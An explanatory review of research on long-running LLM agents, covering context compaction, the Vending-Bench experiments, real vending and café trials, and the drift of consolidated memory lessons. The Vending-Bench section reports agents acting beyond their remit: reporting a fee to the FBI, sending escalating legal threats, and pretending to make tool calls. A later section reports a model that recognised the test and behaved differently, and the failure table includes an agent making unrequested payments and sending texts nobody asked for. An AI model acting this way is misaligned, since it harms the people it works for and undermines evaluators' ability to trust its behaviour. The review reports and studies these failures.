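The simplest remedy is to rewrite the compressor's instructions. In a method called TRACE, Min and colleagues generated three summaries at each of 12 compactions and ranked them by how many extra errors and repeated commands followed. A model then saw the best and worst summary from each set and revised the instructions. The revised instructions also worked for Kimi-K2.7-Code, a model that had played no part in producing them. It solved 84.5% of the AppWorld test tasks with the revised instructions, compared with 46.1% with a standard compaction prompt and 82.7% with its full history. For that model, most of the damage came from the standard instructions rather than from compaction itself.

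Min and Chen instead check each summary after the compressor writes it. A separate model judges whether each entry has a source in relevant app outputs or the previous summary. The harness deletes entries without a source and keeps the rest word for word. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, this raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 64.3% to 73.2%, compared with 78.6% when the agent had the full history.

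This filter tests where an entry came from, not whether it is true. Unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% against 92.2%). The benefit seems to come from sending the agent back to the user's words. In one task, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The compressor recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. After the filter removed that entry, the agent reread the request and set the habit to "no". The filter can also delete useful entries. After it removed a note about who should receive a text message, MiniMax-M3 failed the task in two of three runs. The judge also has to be independent, because when the compressor judged its own entries, the agent did worse than with no filter in three of four settings.

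Chen and colleagues check a summary against what the agent does next. While the compressor writes the summary, the agent continues with its original context for two to four steps on average. A judge then compares the summary with those steps and has it corrected if it lacks something they relied on. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 points on web research and programming tasks. The check works because most errors show up quickly. In the study, 97% of errors in web research and 60% in programming first affected the agent's behaviour at the next step. The check misses errors that first matter much later.

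Training can also make the model better at compaction. Li and colleagues found that the same agent's success on programming tasks ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on which model wrote the summaries. They then used reinforcement learning on complete runs, rewarding both the actions and the summaries when a run solved its task. Their method, CompactionRL, led GLM-4.5-Air to write longer and more detailed summaries. Some of the gain came from practice in working from summaries, since the model improved even when training did not reward it for writing them.

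One reward at the end of a long run gives little information about which summary helped. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a direct measure of how much a summary *m* changes the agent's behaviour:

$$D(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}, s_j)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h, s_j)\big)\right]$$

Here *h* is the full history, $\tilde{h}$ is the compacted context that contains *m*, and $s_j$ is everything since the compaction up to the agent's *j*-th token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the model *π* gives the next token the same probabilities in both contexts, and grows as the probabilities move further apart. The method, RECAP, rewards summaries that keep *D* low and also trains the agent to act after compaction as it would have acted with the full history. RECAP therefore also preserves any mistakes the model would have made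 with the full history.

The table shows the share of tasks solved. For the two training methods, the comparison models were also trained with reinforcement learning, but without the feature being tested.

| Remedy | Model and benchmark | Compaction without the remedy | Compaction with the remedy | No compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised instructions (TRACE) | MiniMax-M3, AppWorld | 71.4% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
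| Deleting unsupported entries | GPT-5.6 Luna, AppWorld | 76.8% | 82.1% | 84.1% |
| Rewarding summaries for task success (CompactionRL) | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 62.5% | 66.4% | 64.0% |
| Rewarding unchanged behaviour (RECAP) | Qwen3.5-4B, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 51.1% | 55.5% |

Each remedy recovers much of the performance lost to compaction, and CompactionRL did slightly better than a model trained and tested with a 160,000-token window. But the gains are only a few points, and the runs usually contained no more than a handful of compactions, while an agent that works for weeks may go through hundreds.

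### Vending-Bench

Experiments on much longer runs show failures that a good summary would not have prevented. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices, collect the takings, and tell a second agent when to restock the machine. Each job is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The model sees only the last 30,000 tokens, although the agent can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases.

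Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It ended its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

Many of these failures began when the agent assumed, on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, that the goods had already arrived. It told the second agent to restock and got an error because the delivery came later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided in one run that the system had failed, announced that it had closed the business, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as theft. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. After a similar mistake, o3-mini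 began to describe its tool calls in words instead of making them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

These agents still had access to the facts. They could have checked the stock again at any time, and in one run Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after hundreds of messages when it noticed the date on an email it had already seen. But they had no step for testing their beliefs, as with the agent that waited for a reply from a colleague it had never contacted. Notes did not help much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one back.

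Backlund and Petersson also tested whether agents failed because their context had filled up. For each of nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the context reached its limit. The correlation was only 0.167. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its context filled. A context stops growing once it reaches its limit, so increasing length cannot explain failures that come long after that point.

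However, nine averages are too few for a firm conclusion, and the test does not rule out forgetting. Once the context is full, the agent loses old text at every step, and for seven of the nine models, sales stopped after that point. In a separate experiment, an agent using GPT-4o mini did worse with a context of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, which gives some support to context rot. That evidence is also weak, because there were only five runs for each size and the results varied widely. The written records of the runs are stronger evidence, because they show the agent forming the false belief about the delivery.

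### Newer models on Vending-Bench 2

In later tests, it is important to distinguish an agent that has lost track of its work from one that runs a business badly. A useful way to tell is to ask whether a correct reminder would fix the mistake. A reminder is enough for an agent that wrongly thinks its stock has arrived, but an agent that knows its costs and still sells too cheaply needs better judgement.

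Andon Labs has since made the test harder with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which the agent runs the machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final account balance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the new version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led, averaging $15,515 (±$1,074) over five runs. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned just over $8,000 in early 2026.

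The margin around GPT-6 Astra's average shows that none of its five runs collapsed as the runs of 2025 did. If one had ended with nothing, the margin would have been more than three times as large, whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. Some runs may still have included bad weeks from which the agent recovered. The best models of 2026 can keep a simple business going for a simulated year.

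They are still far from running it well. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. Most of the recorded mistakes are errors of judgement. According to Futurism, GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one supplier before agreeing what to order, and that supplier had already gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

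A generally stronger model does not always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the $11,182 of the older Opus 5. In his 2026 talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson recalled a similar drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. He connected it with Anthropic's decision to remove a part of the training meant to develop business skills. If he is right, some differences in score reflect business training and not how well the models keep track of their work. But Petersson was interpreting a published description of the training, and nobody tested his explanation.

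Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, came only twelfth in a year-long vending machine test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports Andon Labs' account. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. It then suspected tricks throughout the year, taking a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, though the account does not establish that suspicion caused the small orders. This failure differs from those of 2025 because the model was right that it was in a test, and the test does include dishonest suppliers, but it took that belief too far.

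### Agents in real shops

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in a real shop, and real customers cause problems that nobody planned. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines run by six language models, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs ran one of its trials, Project Vend, with Anthropic. IntuitionLabs' profile *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase lost money as mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit added up. The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model and new instructions, tools and roles all at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. Futurism reports that in a related trial at the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025, a Claude agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran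 out of money.

According to Petersson, vending machines became workable about six months after the first deployments, and Andon Labs eventually considered them too easy. It moved on to a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where agents posted job advertisements, interviewed people by phone and hired staff. This work takes a good deal of coherence, but both businesses did poorly. The café lost 6,000 (Petersson did not name the currency) in a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro, which once agreed to a 99% discount because a customer asked. GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini and seemed to do better, but the two periods are not comparable because it took over after the publicity of the opening had passed.

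We can't estimate a failure rate from these trials, because there is only one café and the same month can't be repeated. The people who describe the trials also tend to pick the most striking incidents. With those limits in mind, the reported failures look more like poor judgement than lost coherence. For example, the agent that gave a 99% discount still knew the price of a sandwich.

Choosing a business may be even harder than running one. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up with their own business ideas and try to make a profit in the real world. By early December 2026, eight of these businesses, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes, had made zero to four sales each, and each had lost between $18 and $503. The sums are small, and the figures do not show whether the agents lost track of their work or had bad ideas.

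Better memory would not have prevented one of the agent's mistakes at the café. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the opening hours, it studied the sales records and concluded that the hours were ideal because the café sold nothing outside them. But the café had never been open at other times, so the records, which the agent remembered correctly, could only include sales from the hours it had scheduled.

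## Why do an agent's lessons get worse as it keeps rewriting them?

Consolidation is the distilling of trajectories from past tasks into lessons for later ones. It has much the same problem as compacting an agent's history within a run, because a model again replaces a detailed record with a shorter text. An agent that works for months may revise the same lessons hundreds of times. Zhang and colleagues, whose agent on GLM 5.2 doubled its score and then lost the whole gain, ran a long series of experiments on these revisions. They found that lessons often help at first and then get worse, even when every trajectory behind them is correct.

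### One pass or a stream of updates

An agent can consolidate its trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ in a single pass, reading them all together:

$$M = \mathcal{C}(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n)$$

Or it can update its memory after every task or small batch, as an agent at work normally has to:

$$M_t = \mathcal{C}(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the model that writes the lessons. In the streamed version, as in repeated compaction, earlier trajectories can affect the new memory only through the previous memory, $M_{t-1}$. If the model misread the first trajectory, that mistake affects how it reads the second, and it can no longer go back to the first to check.

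Zhang and colleagues built ARC-AGI Stream, a supply of puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test in which the solver works out a rule from examples. Each puzzle shows ten pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule determines which objects to select, such as the largest one or everything inside a frame, and whether to recolour, mirror or shift them. There are six ways of selecting objects, and each defines a family of puzzles. Because the experimenters know the family and correct program for every puzzle, they can tell when a lesson has mixed up puzzles that need different rules.

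### Failing on problems the model had already solved

GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. It then consolidated lessons from the same 19 puzzles, with the correct solutions in front of it. In the streamed version, it updated its memory after each puzzle and went through the whole set repeatedly. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19, or 52.6%. With lessons written in one pass over the same solutions, it still solved 18. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles the model failed, but that is roughly the share it still solved.)

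In one run of this kind, the memory ended up with a single lesson, although the 19 puzzles came from all six families. The lesson was to treat the largest object as a frame, delete everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside it. GPT-5.4 then followed this lesson on a new puzzle, whose rule was to erase every object of one colour, and failed all ten test grids. Without memory, it passed all ten with an eight-line program.

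The fall from 100% may exaggerate the harm. The problems were chosen because the model had solved them, but its results vary between attempts, so it would probably fail some of them next time anyway. This does not affect the comparison between one-pass and streamed lessons. Over ten repetitions, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with streamed ones. One-pass consolidation is therefore more harmful than the first run suggested, but streaming was clearly worse.

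Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger test on 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory.

| Memory | Average accuracy over ten runs | Puzzles solved in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of streamed consolidation | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After the first round, average accuracy had hardly changed, yet the model failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs. Bad luck cannot explain this, because a model with an even chance of solving a puzzle would fail it ten times in a row only about one time in a thousand. On the other 22 puzzles, its average accuracy works out at 83%, up from at most 63% without memory. The lessons helped on some puzzles and hurt on others, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in the average.

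Performance fell another 17 points over the next nine rounds, even though the model reread every correct solution in each round. It seems more likely that the old lessons distorted what the model wrote when it reread the solutions than that they only faded with time, because rereading should have restored faded lessons.

### Memory that helps at first

Performance follows a similar curve on more realistic tasks. WebShop is a simulated online shop in which an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 20% of the time without memory. With Agent Workflow Memory, a method that distils trajectories into reusable procedures, it succeeded 64% of the time using lessons from 8 examples but only 20% using lessons from 128, the same as without memory. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments, scores peaked around the 20th update and had sometimes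 fallen below the no-memory baseline by the 100th.

Starting with good lessons does not prevent the decline. For ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful trajectories, and the much weaker GPT-5-nano then rewrote those lessons 200 times as it read more of the trajectories. An agent using Qwen3.5-27B solved 19 of 48 tasks without memory, 41 with the original lessons, and 22 with the final ones. Agents using two smaller Qwen models improved over the first 20 rewrites, to 35 tasks each, but ended at 15 and 16, about as many as they had solved without memory. Some of this decline may have happened because GPT-5-nano writes lessons poorly.

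Stronger models also had this problem when they managed their own memory. In the 400-step experiment, a coding agent could freely inspect, revise and delete entries. The table gives the agent's accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Peak | Step 400 | Step 400 minus no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% (step 32) | 68% | −10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% (step 64) | 48% | +8 points |
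| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% (step 64) | 22% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% (step 128) | 18% | −10 points |

All four models scored lower after their peak, but only two ended below their no-memory baseline. Claude Sonnet 5 kept nearly half its gain, although the paper's caption says every model fell to its baseline or below. One puzzle is worth two points, so GPT-5.5's initial gain was a single puzzle. Picking the best of several noisy scores as the peak also exaggerates both the peak and the fall that follows. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each fell by 11 puzzles, which is better evidence of a real decline than GPT-5.5's fall of six.

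The same caution applies to a comparison of seven published memory systems, in which every system finished below its best score in at least one setting. A final score can never be higher than the best one, so chance alone would produce some drops. But a few were far too large to be explained by chance, such as ACE's 50-point loss on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini. LangMem lost nothing on WebShop with Claude Sonnet 5.

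### How a lesson goes wrong

To draw a lesson from several trajectories, a model first has to decide which of them belong together. When GPT-5.4 had to turn every puzzle into a lesson immediately, it often combined different families of puzzles. It began one lesson with a correct instruction to keep the objects inside a frame and delete the rest. It then added an instruction to find an object of the same shape outside the frame and copy its colour onto the centre of the matching object inside. Shape matching belongs to a second family and colour markers to a third, and no puzzle in the set needed this combination. GPT-5.4 could tell the families apart if it had time. When it was free to keep raw examples, it stored some from all six families, but only after seeing 568 puzzles.

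A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. In 8 of the 48 ALFWorld test tasks, the agent has to examine an object under a desk lamp. After 200 rewrites, 21 of the 38 lessons in memory opened with the advice to always light the target with the desk lamp. Useful advice for other tasks had disappeared, such as that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the same weakness in self-improving agents generally. An update that helps with the current task often has overly broad conditions of use, so success on that task is a poor reason to store it.

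Zhang and colleagues measured the harm from one such lesson by deleting it. The lesson, one of eight that an agent had for WebShop, was to keep going to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared. It did not define "suitable" or set a limit on the search. Without it, GPT-5.4-mini made 14 perfect purchases out of 50 instead of 7, and GPT-5-mini made 23 instead of 18. Both models turned fewer than half as many pages. Each version ran only once, so the size of the gains is uncertain, but the drop in page turns leaves little doubt that the lesson had kept the models paging through results.

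Lessons become too narrow when the tasks behind them are too alike. In one experiment, a model repeatedly consolidated puzzles from a single family. It still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Similarly, one overly narrow lesson from ALFWorld was to put a mug straight into the cabinet once it was hot, although other heating tasks end at a countertop, a shelf or a side table.

In a plain-language account of the work, Zhang and colleagues offer a common explanation for much of this. When a model updates a lesson, it generates new text based on the old text rather than editing the old text directly. Specific details are the hardest part of a text to predict, so they are the most likely to drop out, and the lesson drifts towards what the model expects a good lesson to look like. For example, GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory of one puzzle (recolour the largest object) 50 times.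 The first version mentioned "max size". By the fiftieth, the instruction was to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", and the attribute was no longer named. Du calls this summarization drift and warns that the resulting generic history fails on unusual cases. The explanation fits lessons that become vague, but it does not obviously cover those that become too specific.

Keeping a vote count for each lesson does not prevent the drift. ExpeL, another memory system, does this, and its top lesson on ALFWorld began as specific advice about tasks that require examining one object using another. After 200 updates, it had become advice to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal, which any agent does anyway. By then it had 99 votes, many of them for earlier wordings.

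Sometimes a single update erases most of a memory. In another ALFWorld run, one update merged 50 lessons totaling 48,506 characters into one lesson of 1,960 characters. Agents then solved between 6 and 13 fewer of the 48 tasks, though still more than they solved without memory. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), the paper that introduced ACE, reported a worse case in an older system that rewrote its whole memory at every step. On AppWorld, one rewrite cut the memory from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without memory.

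### Which part of the update does the damage

Lessons could get worse in three ways as a model updates them from a stream of trajectories. The model may lose information when it first summarises a trajectory, its old lessons may bias how it reads new trajectories, or repeated editing may degrade existing lessons. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these effects by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see and do at each update. The model worked through 400 puzzles one at a time, and they tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families.

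| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and edit lessons (the normal method) | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw trajectories and write no lessons | 76.6% |
| No memory | 38.6% |

Accuracy is 20.8 points higher in the third row than in the first, which differs only in letting the model edit lessons in place. It is 20 points higher in the fourth row than in the second, which differs only in letting the model see its old lessons. The paper calls editing in place the most damaging step, but by these figures the bias from old lessons is about as harmful. Deleting lessons helps, since the version that could add and delete scored 14 points higher than the one that could only add.

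The evidence that the first summary loses information is weaker. Even with the old lessons hidden, the model scored 6.6 points lower than it did with raw trajectories. But those trajectories contained the correct programs as code. When Zhang and colleagues stored the trajectories in ordinary language, as the lessons were, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as when the old lessons were hidden. Most of the gap may therefore come from the lack of code in the lessons.

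The middle three scores also have no error margins, while the normal method's score varied by about 7 points from run to run. Hiding old lessons stopped helping when the model updated its memory after every eight puzzles, perhaps because the model also uses old lessons to decide where new material belongs. Without seeing them, it could not avoid duplicates, so it stored almost five times as many lessons and eventually ran out of context. Larger batches were a simpler improvement, and the normal method with 32 puzzles per update reached 59.0% accuracy after 400 puzzles.

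An independent experiment gives some evidence that repeatedly editing lessons does harm. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. The model succeeded in 64.2% of attempts without memory, 54.6% when it could repeatedly rewrite its lessons, 70.1% when it could only add lessons, and 72.9% when it could add and delete them. The comparison is imperfect because the add-and-delete method is Song and colleagues' own proposal and also tells the model to state when each lesson applies.

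The same study found that lessons can do harm even if they are never rewritten. When the model drew lessons from single attempts and only added them, it scored 61.3%, less than with no memory. The lessons that led to the 70.1% score came from comparing eight attempts at the same task, which makes it easier to tell a bad plan from a good plan badly carried out. In a longer test on programming tasks, ReasoningBank, a system that adds lessons and never merges or removes them, helped at first and then fell below the no-memory baseline. By the 400th task it held 665 entries, compared with 83 for Hippo. Banning rewriting therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, because bad lessons stay in memory and distract the agent from good ones.

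### Long contexts and badly worded prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a growing memory does harm simply by making the context longer. They padded the prompt with unrelated, unsolved puzzles. Going from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000 lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 28.2% to 24.6% and GPT-5.5's from 44.2% to 42.0%, much smaller drops than those from streamed consolidation. However, both prompts were already long. GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% with no memory in the main experiment, so if the two experiments are comparable, the first 99,000 tokens may have lowered its accuracy more than the next 690,000 did.

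Other results are more convincing evidence that the memory's size does not explain the decline. The ALFWorld memory never held more than 50 lessons, yet it kept getting worse. Raw trajectories take up more space than the lessons drawn from them, but accuracy did not decline as the trajectories accumulated.

The wording of the prompts cannot explain why streaming did worse than a single pass, because both used the same prompts. To test whether better wording could help with a damaged memory, Zhang and colleagues had an automatic optimiser rewrite the solver's instructions. This raised accuracy after ten rounds of streaming from 47.9% to 66.3%. The optimised prompt told the solver to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint, not a correct rule", so at least part of the improvement probably came from relying on the memory less. The optimiser changed only the instructions for using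 lessons. Better instructions for writing them might prevent more of the damage, as revised compressor instructions removed most of the harm from compaction in one model.

### The difference from catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks can also get worse with experience, through a better-known process called catastrophic forgetting. A network that trains on new tasks loses its ability to do old ones because the new training overwrites the weights that the old tasks relied on. Engineers usually counter this by mixing old examples into the new training or by limiting how much the weights can change.

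Faulty lessons leave an agent's original weights unchanged, so deleting the memory restores its old performance. The decline does not require new tasks, since GPT-5.4 got worse at the same 19 puzzles while rereading their solutions. Mixing different tasks, which should reduce catastrophic forgetting, made the lessons worse because the model merged procedures that did not belong together.

Faulty memories also contain claims that were never true, which forgetting alone can't explain. In a run of 200 puzzles, GPT-5.4 could see both its failed and successful attempts. Two of the five lessons in its final memory described a rule for shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, but no puzzle had such a rule. Zhang and colleagues traced the false rule to a line of code that recurred in the failed programs and erased the leftmost cell of a row.

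The two problems overlap. On a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, an agent that consolidated everything into one memory finished 203 points behind an agent that wrote fresh lessons for each task. Its memory collected overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast and useless ones about twenty times as fast, according to a language model that labelled them. This looks more like new tasks interfering with old ones. The remedies overlap too, because an agent that keeps its raw trajectories can return to old examples, much as engineers mix old examples into a network's training.

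### When lessons still help

Consolidated memory often beats having no memory, even when raw trajectories would be better still. Over four repetitions on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini solved 52% of tasks without memory, between 57% and 75% with lessons from three different systems, and 91% with the full set of trajectories. For GPT-5-mini, only one of the three systems clearly helped. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with ACE's lessons (74%) than with any selection of trajectories (at most 70%) or with no memory (68%). In these tests, a model had already summarised each "raw" trajectory separately, so the comparison shows the harm from merging and rewriting but provides little evidence about summarising itself.

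*EmbodiedEvo* (2026), a study of coding agents that control robots, found that distilled lessons led to scores similar to those from full histories while using 11.3% fewer tokens. The lessons paired each correction with the conditions for using it and a way to check the result. The agent stopped changing them before the test, so they did not go through a long series of rewrites.

Rewriting may also be less harmful to facts than to procedures, because a procedure can become useless if it loses a single condition, while a fact such as a user's job can survive rewording. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite its memory after each of ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Afterward, the model correctly answered 76% of questions about what users had told it, and older facts were no harder to recall than recent ones. A control that kept only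 the latest conversation, cut to the same length, answered 14% correctly. That control is a much weaker baseline than a complete history, and ten rewrites are few compared with the hundreds in the ALFWorld runs.

An agent can't keep everything indefinitely, because its history grows without limit and its context window does not. It would also still have to work out what the separate episodes have in common. But keeping only a selection can work well. With 64 trajectories, GPT-5.4-mini solved 89% of the ALFWorld tasks, almost as many as with the full set. When Zhang and colleagues let an agent choose between keeping, deleting and consolidating puzzles, it kept mostly raw examples. Those examples accounted for nearly all of its improvement, and its consolidated lessons alone never raised its score above the no-memory baseline.

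One reason may be that agents largely ignore lessons when they have something more concrete to follow. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) gave agents both raw trajectories and condensed lessons. Altering the trajectories changed what the agents did, but altering the lessons made little difference. In the puzzle experiments where lessons did the most harm, the agent had no trajectories.

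An agent that must rewrite its lessons can test the new version before discarding the old one. *The Past Is Prologue* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller called Janus that does this whenever an update changes the memory in an unusual direction. Janus runs the agent with each version on about 25 earlier tasks and keeps the version that scores higher. Across six sets of questions and programming problems, this raised average accuracy by 2.7 to 4.6 points over the same memory systems without the check. The method needs earlier tasks with known answers, which an agent doing open-ended work may not have.

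## How do false and irrelevant memories mislead an agent?

A lesson can do harm even if no model ever rewrites it. It may be false from the start, or true but irrelevant to the task. In both cases, the agent can fail a task it would have solved with no memory.

### One lesson from writing to use

Lee and colleagues traced one false lesson back to a training run in ALFWorld. Some ALFWorld tasks require the agent to look at an object under a desk lamp, and the simulator ends the task only when the agent is holding the object with the lamp on. In this run, the agent switched on the lamp while a pencil lay beside it on the desk, but the task continued for several turns until the agent picked up the pencil. The run was labeled only "success", which did not show which action had completed the task. ExpeL, the memory system that counts votes for its lessons, had to infer the requirement from this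 run and several others, and it saved a rule that the object could be "either on the surface or in your hand".

Later, an agent had to look at a vase under the lamp. It had the rule in its prompt, so it switched on the lamp beside the vase, declared the task finished, and failed. The same agent solved the task without the rule.

A model has to guess even more when it learns from a failed run, because the label doesn't show which action caused the failure. In PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks, a model read a failed run, blamed a procedure that works, and saved a lesson ruling it out. An agent later followed that lesson and failed, although another lesson in its memory recommended the procedure.

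ExpeL puts every rule in the prompt. A large memory does not fit there, so many systems retrieve only memories from the tasks most similar to the new one. But the similarity between two tasks is no evidence that the lesson retrieved is true.

Agents also tend to do what their memories suggest. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with three agents. One queried hospital records, another planned the path of a self-driving car, and a third detected attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, now an old and weak model, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 behaved the same way.

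### Sorting 355 failures

To find out how often memory causes failures, Lee and colleagues tested five memory systems, including two of their own, on eight sets of tasks with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three of its runs without memory. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful run of the same task, found the first turn where the runs diverged in a way that led to the failure, and chose a cause. It could name memory as the cause only if the agent referred to a stored item in its reasoning or followed steps that the item prescribed.

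| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The item was wrong | 70 | The lamp rule |
| The item was sound but out of scope | 41 | A friend's message asked for an online order and a payment request. Following a lesson about answering messages, the agent also sent the friend a text, which nobody had asked for |
| The agent misused a sound item | 45 | From a lesson that the items in a shop order can change only once, the agent inferred that it could change the address repeatedly |
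| The agent missed a better item | 28 | The agent followed a lesson about searching contacts, ignored one about reading every page of results, and missed one of six friends |
| No link to memory | 171 | The agent topped up a payment account without being asked, which no lesson had suggested |

Memory therefore visibly contributed to 184 of the failures, or 52%. The causes varied by system. Wrong rules caused 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures. Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures, had 68 failures, and wrong items caused only 2 of them. In another 24, the agent misused a sound procedure or applied it outside its scope. Both systems learned only from successful runs in this experiment, so the difference may come from what they store. A list of steps that worked contains fewer general claims that could be false.

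These counts depend on the reasoning the agent wrote down, which may not show what influenced it. Memory may have contributed to some of the 171 failures where the written reasoning showed no link to it, and many of the 171 were probably bad luck.

### Gain, regression and chance

Chance also affects the two rates that Lee and colleagues report, gain and regression. Let $B_i$ be the majority result of three runs on task *i* without memory, and $M_{i,t}$ the result of run *t* with memory, where 1 is a success and 0 a failure. Then

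$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 1 \mid B_i = 0)$$

$$\text{Regression} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 0 \mid B_i = 1)$$

A task counts as solved even if the agent solved it in only two of three runs, and the agent may well fail such a task on the next run. This partly explains why even the control, a rerun without memory, had a regression of 9.7%. The stricter rule behind the 355 failures does not fully rule out chance failures either. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it three times in a row, and still has a 10% chance of failing the next attempt.

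The three older systems (ExpeL, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory) had regression rates close to the control or above it. Even where the rate was close to the control, memory may still have caused harm, because good lessons can make some tasks more reliable while bad ones break others. Gain also needs to be compared with the control, since a rerun will solve some previously failed tasks by luck. The older systems beat the control's gain by 7 to 14 points.

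### Linking lessons to their evidence

The pencil run contained the evidence that the lamp rule was false, but the agent looking at the vase had no access to that run. Lee and colleagues' remedy, WikiTrace, stores each lesson with links to the raw trajectory and to a summary of why the run succeeded or failed. It never merges or edits lessons. The agent starts with all the lessons in its prompt. Its instructions are to open the source run whenever an action fails, or when a lesson lacks a needed detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run.

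WikiTrace raised the average score from 79.5 without memory to 90.2, while the older systems reached 80.3 to 81.7. Its regression was 4.5%, less than half that of the control, so the agent failed fewer previously solved tasks than if it had simply tried again.

However, most of the improvement came from writing separate lessons for each run and leaving them unchanged, rather than from the links. A version with the same lessons but no access to the source runs scored 87.0, with a regression of 6.5%, which accounts for 7.5 of the 10.7 points. The remaining 3.2 points may not come entirely from reading the sources, because the version without links also lacked the instructions to check doubtful lessons. Those instructions may have made the WikiTrace agent more selective, since even in runs where it never opened a source, it did better than the other version and reported using 19% to 28% fewer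 lessons.

The evidence for the links is better in runs where something went wrong. Agents that opened a source run after a blocked action, an obstacle or a doubt about a lesson led the version without links by 10.4 points. When they opened one although nothing had gone wrong, they led by 3.7 points. The agents chose when to look, so this comparison is not controlled either.

Links also made it safer to learn from failures. On PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, lessons from failed runs helped more than lessons from successful ones, and the two together helped most. But without links, lessons from failed runs alone caused the highest regression, at 9.3% and 9.4%, which links reduced to 7.1% and 8.9%.

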